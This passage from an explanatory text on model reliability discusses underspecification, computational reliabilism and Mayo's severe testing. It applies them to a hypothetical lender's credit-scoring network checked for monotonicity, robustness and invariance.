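Whether this lowers test accuracy depends on why the unwanted models score well. The pneumonia records contain the dangerous asthma pattern, so a model without it fits them less well. Where models with and without the unwanted behaviour fit the data equally well, the requirement need not lower accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues examined networks that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records. The networks relied partly on the time of day at which staff took blood tests, which depends on hospital routine as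 well as on the patient. When the researchers shifted the times in the test data, performance fell by different amounts in different networks. A network trained without the time of day did just as well on the original test data. The researchers call this result preliminary, but it fits Koklev's finding that monotonicity constraints barely lowered accuracy on his two largest credit datasets.

Later work builds on this idea. *A 6 or a 9?* (2025) links underspecification to the Rashomon set, the set of models whose accuracy is close to the best available. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026), on financial time series, raises the question of whether that set contains monotone or fair models that are no less accurate. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) adds requirements from doctors' experience to prostate cancer models and studies their effect at different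 degrees of underspecification. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) formalises the smallest stress test that can decide between two models that fit the same data. In the epidemic example, one measurement of *D* would be enough.

Differences in results between random seeds also weaken claims that one model beats another. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) cites an estimate that 86% of medical-imaging classification papers had more than a 5% chance of claiming a false improvement. The paper adds variation between seeds to that calculation, so claiming an improvement requires stronger evidence.

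### Why a property selects along one dimension

Choosing models that pass one test does little to improve results on other tests unless the tests are related. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned their 100 BERT models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and all of them were between 83.4% and 84.4% accurate on one standard test set. The models ranked similarly on two versions of a test with spelling errors, with a correlation of 0.8. The correlation between the spelling tests and tests with antonyms was between 0 and 0.2.

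Suppose an engineer picks the best of 100 models on the spelling test. If the scores are roughly normal, that model will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average on spelling. If spelling and antonym scores have a correlation of 0.1, it will be only about 0.25 standard deviations above average on antonyms.

Selecting for several unrelated properties quickly leaves few or no candidates. If each of three unrelated properties holds for one model in five, all three hold for one in 125, and there is a 45% chance that none of the 100 candidates has all three. The engineer then has to train the model to have the properties. Either way, someone has to think of each property first. Checking the lender's network only for monotonicity in income won't show how it treats applicants who have just moved house.

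### Trust without following every step

Philosophers debated a similar question about simulations before they turned to neural networks. Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who doesn't know all the steps that matter for justifying its result. A simulation takes too many steps for anyone to check, so it may seem that nobody is entitled to believe its output.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, reply with a view they call computational reliabilism. They adapt Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a good espresso machine, whose next cup is likely to be good because the machine is reliable. On this view, people can justifiably believe a simulation's results without following each step, provided that the simulation is reliable. Unlike Goldman,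 Durán and Formanek also expect scientists to give reasons for thinking so. They name four sources of reliability:

- **Verification and validation.** Engineers check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers compare several different models of the same thing. For example, two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one of individuals and one of whole populations, agreed closely on when it would peak. They differed by 5% to 10% on how many people it would affect.
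- **A history of successes and failures.** Techniques that have worked before lend support to new simulations that use them.
- **Expert knowledge.** Experts choose the assumptions and judge which results are plausible.

Durán and Formanek consider verification and validation a strong source and expert knowledge on its own a rather weak one, though they offer no way to measure the difference. Each source must itself be reliable. For example, a simulation that starts from random positions is only as good as its random number generator. They admit they can't say where this chain of reliable processes ends.

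The sources provide less support for a learned model. Code verification requires a known convergence rate, which most neural networks lack. Robustness analysis requires models that differ in relevant ways. Fifty networks trained on the same photographs may share the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the view to machine learning and denies that accuracy alone makes a model reliable. His example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to separate criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photographs and reported an AUC of 0.954. Durán takes this to mean that about 95% of the classifications were right, although AUC measures how well a model ranks cases. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original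 network had not simply memorised noise. Durán objects that facial traits do not justify believing that someone is a criminal, however well the network separates the photographs. He therefore wants evidence from scientific practice and the wider research community as well as from technical performance. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes such evidence as defeasible, meaning that later findings can overturn it.

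### When there is no independent check

Duede (2022) points out in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that opacity doesn't matter when people can confirm an output in some other way, such as by synthesising a molecule that a network has proposed. But he argues that when scientists treat the output itself as the finding, accuracy on held-out data can't justify trust in it, partly because of D'Amour and colleagues' results. Opacity also makes it hard to tell which of several equally accurate models to discard.

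A track record also requires an independent way to check which past outputs were right. The lender learns whether approved applicants repay, but never whether refused applicants would have repaid. It therefore can't tell from its record which applicants the network wrongly refused, however long the network is in use. A monotonicity check covers refused applicants too, but it can't show whether the approval threshold is too high.

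Grote, Genin and Sullivan raise a related objection in *Reliability in Machine Learning*. Two of the four sources, the history of use and expert knowledge, assume a field with settled standards for using such models. Machine learning often unsettles those standards. People still dispute, for example, how much weight judges should give to algorithmic risk estimates. Computational reliabilism may therefore assume that we can already judge these models, which is what it is supposed to help us do.

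Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that reliability also depends on the user. If a rescue robot labels an object "door, 100%", an inexperienced operator may take this as certain, while a developer who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The same output can therefore lead to reliable beliefs in one person and unreliable ones in another. They also criticize Durán and Formanek for not saying how often a process must be right to count as reliable, and argue that the threshold should depend on what is morally at stake. Since most users can't assess this themselves, Schmidt and Blatt recommend certification by independent institutions. Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, doubts that evidence from outside a system can be enough, because some of its internal features are indispensable to its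 reliability.

### Would the check have failed?

The philosopher Deborah Mayo offers a different standard, called severe testing. *Confirming the Null* (2024) quotes her definition, under which a claim passes a severe test if the evidence fits it and the test would very probably have produced a worse fit had the claim been false. *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* (2024) explains that severity is a property of the test procedure and its error probabilities, not of the data alone. In Mayo's account, scientists start by testing narrow claims and can test broad theories severely only later.

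By this standard, checking a network at 1,000 random points in a region is a severe test of the claim that it fails on less than 1% of the region, because a network that failed on more would pass at all 1,000 points at most about once in 23,000 tries. The same check is not a severe test of the claim that the network never fails, since the points could easily miss an area as small as the thin strip in the two-neuron example.

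A sound verifier never reports a proof of a false property, so a proof is the most severe possible test of the property itself. In practice, the test's severity depends on how likely the verifier is to have a bug. Benchmarks with planted counterexamples help engineers judge that likelihood.

The severity of a check also depends on whether the property was built into the model. A boosted tree model with a monotonicity constraint would be monotone even if it had been trained on shuffled repayment records, so its monotonicity is no evidence that it learned the real effect of income. Monotonicity in an unconstrained network is some evidence that it did, because a network that had fitted noise would probably violate monotonicity somewhere.

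Wu and Zhang's test with random labels was a severe test of whether the photographs contain a real pattern. It was a poor test of whether faces reveal criminality, because the network would also have passed if it had picked up a difference between the sources of the two sets of photographs.

### What the lender may claim

Suppose a lender's network correctly predicts the outcome of 90% of 10,000 held-out loans from last year. A verifier has proved that the score never falls as income rises, and that the decision is locally robust around most of the test applicants. In a test on 3,000 random couples, swapping the partners did not change the score. The table shows what the lender might conclude under each view.

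| Claim | Severe testing | Computational reliabilism |
|---|---|---|
| More income never lowers the score | supported, if the verifier is sound | justified, given reasons to trust the verifier |
| Swapping partners changes the score for fewer than 1 in 1,000 such couples | supported at 95% confidence | justified |
| More than 88% of decisions are right for loans like last year's | strongly supported | justified |
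| This applicant will repay | not tested | justified, if 90% is reliable enough for the decision |
| The network will be as accurate in a recession | not tested | justified only with other evidence, such as a record from earlier recessions |
| The network approximates the right decision for every possible applicant | not tested | not justified |

The views differ most on the fourth claim. Computational reliabilism concerns belief in individual results, so a reliable network can justify a belief about one applicant. The severe test in the third row concerns the network's overall accuracy, and a network that was wrong about this applicant would have passed it just as easily. A lender can accept both verdicts, since reliabilism addresses what to believe now and severe testing addresses what the tests have ruled out.

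The three properties add almost no evidence for the last two claims beyond what the test accuracy provides. A network that misclassified every applicant in a recession could still be monotone, robust and invariant to the order of the partners. To test the fifth claim severely, the lender would need repayment records from a recession, including records for some applicants whom the network would have refused.
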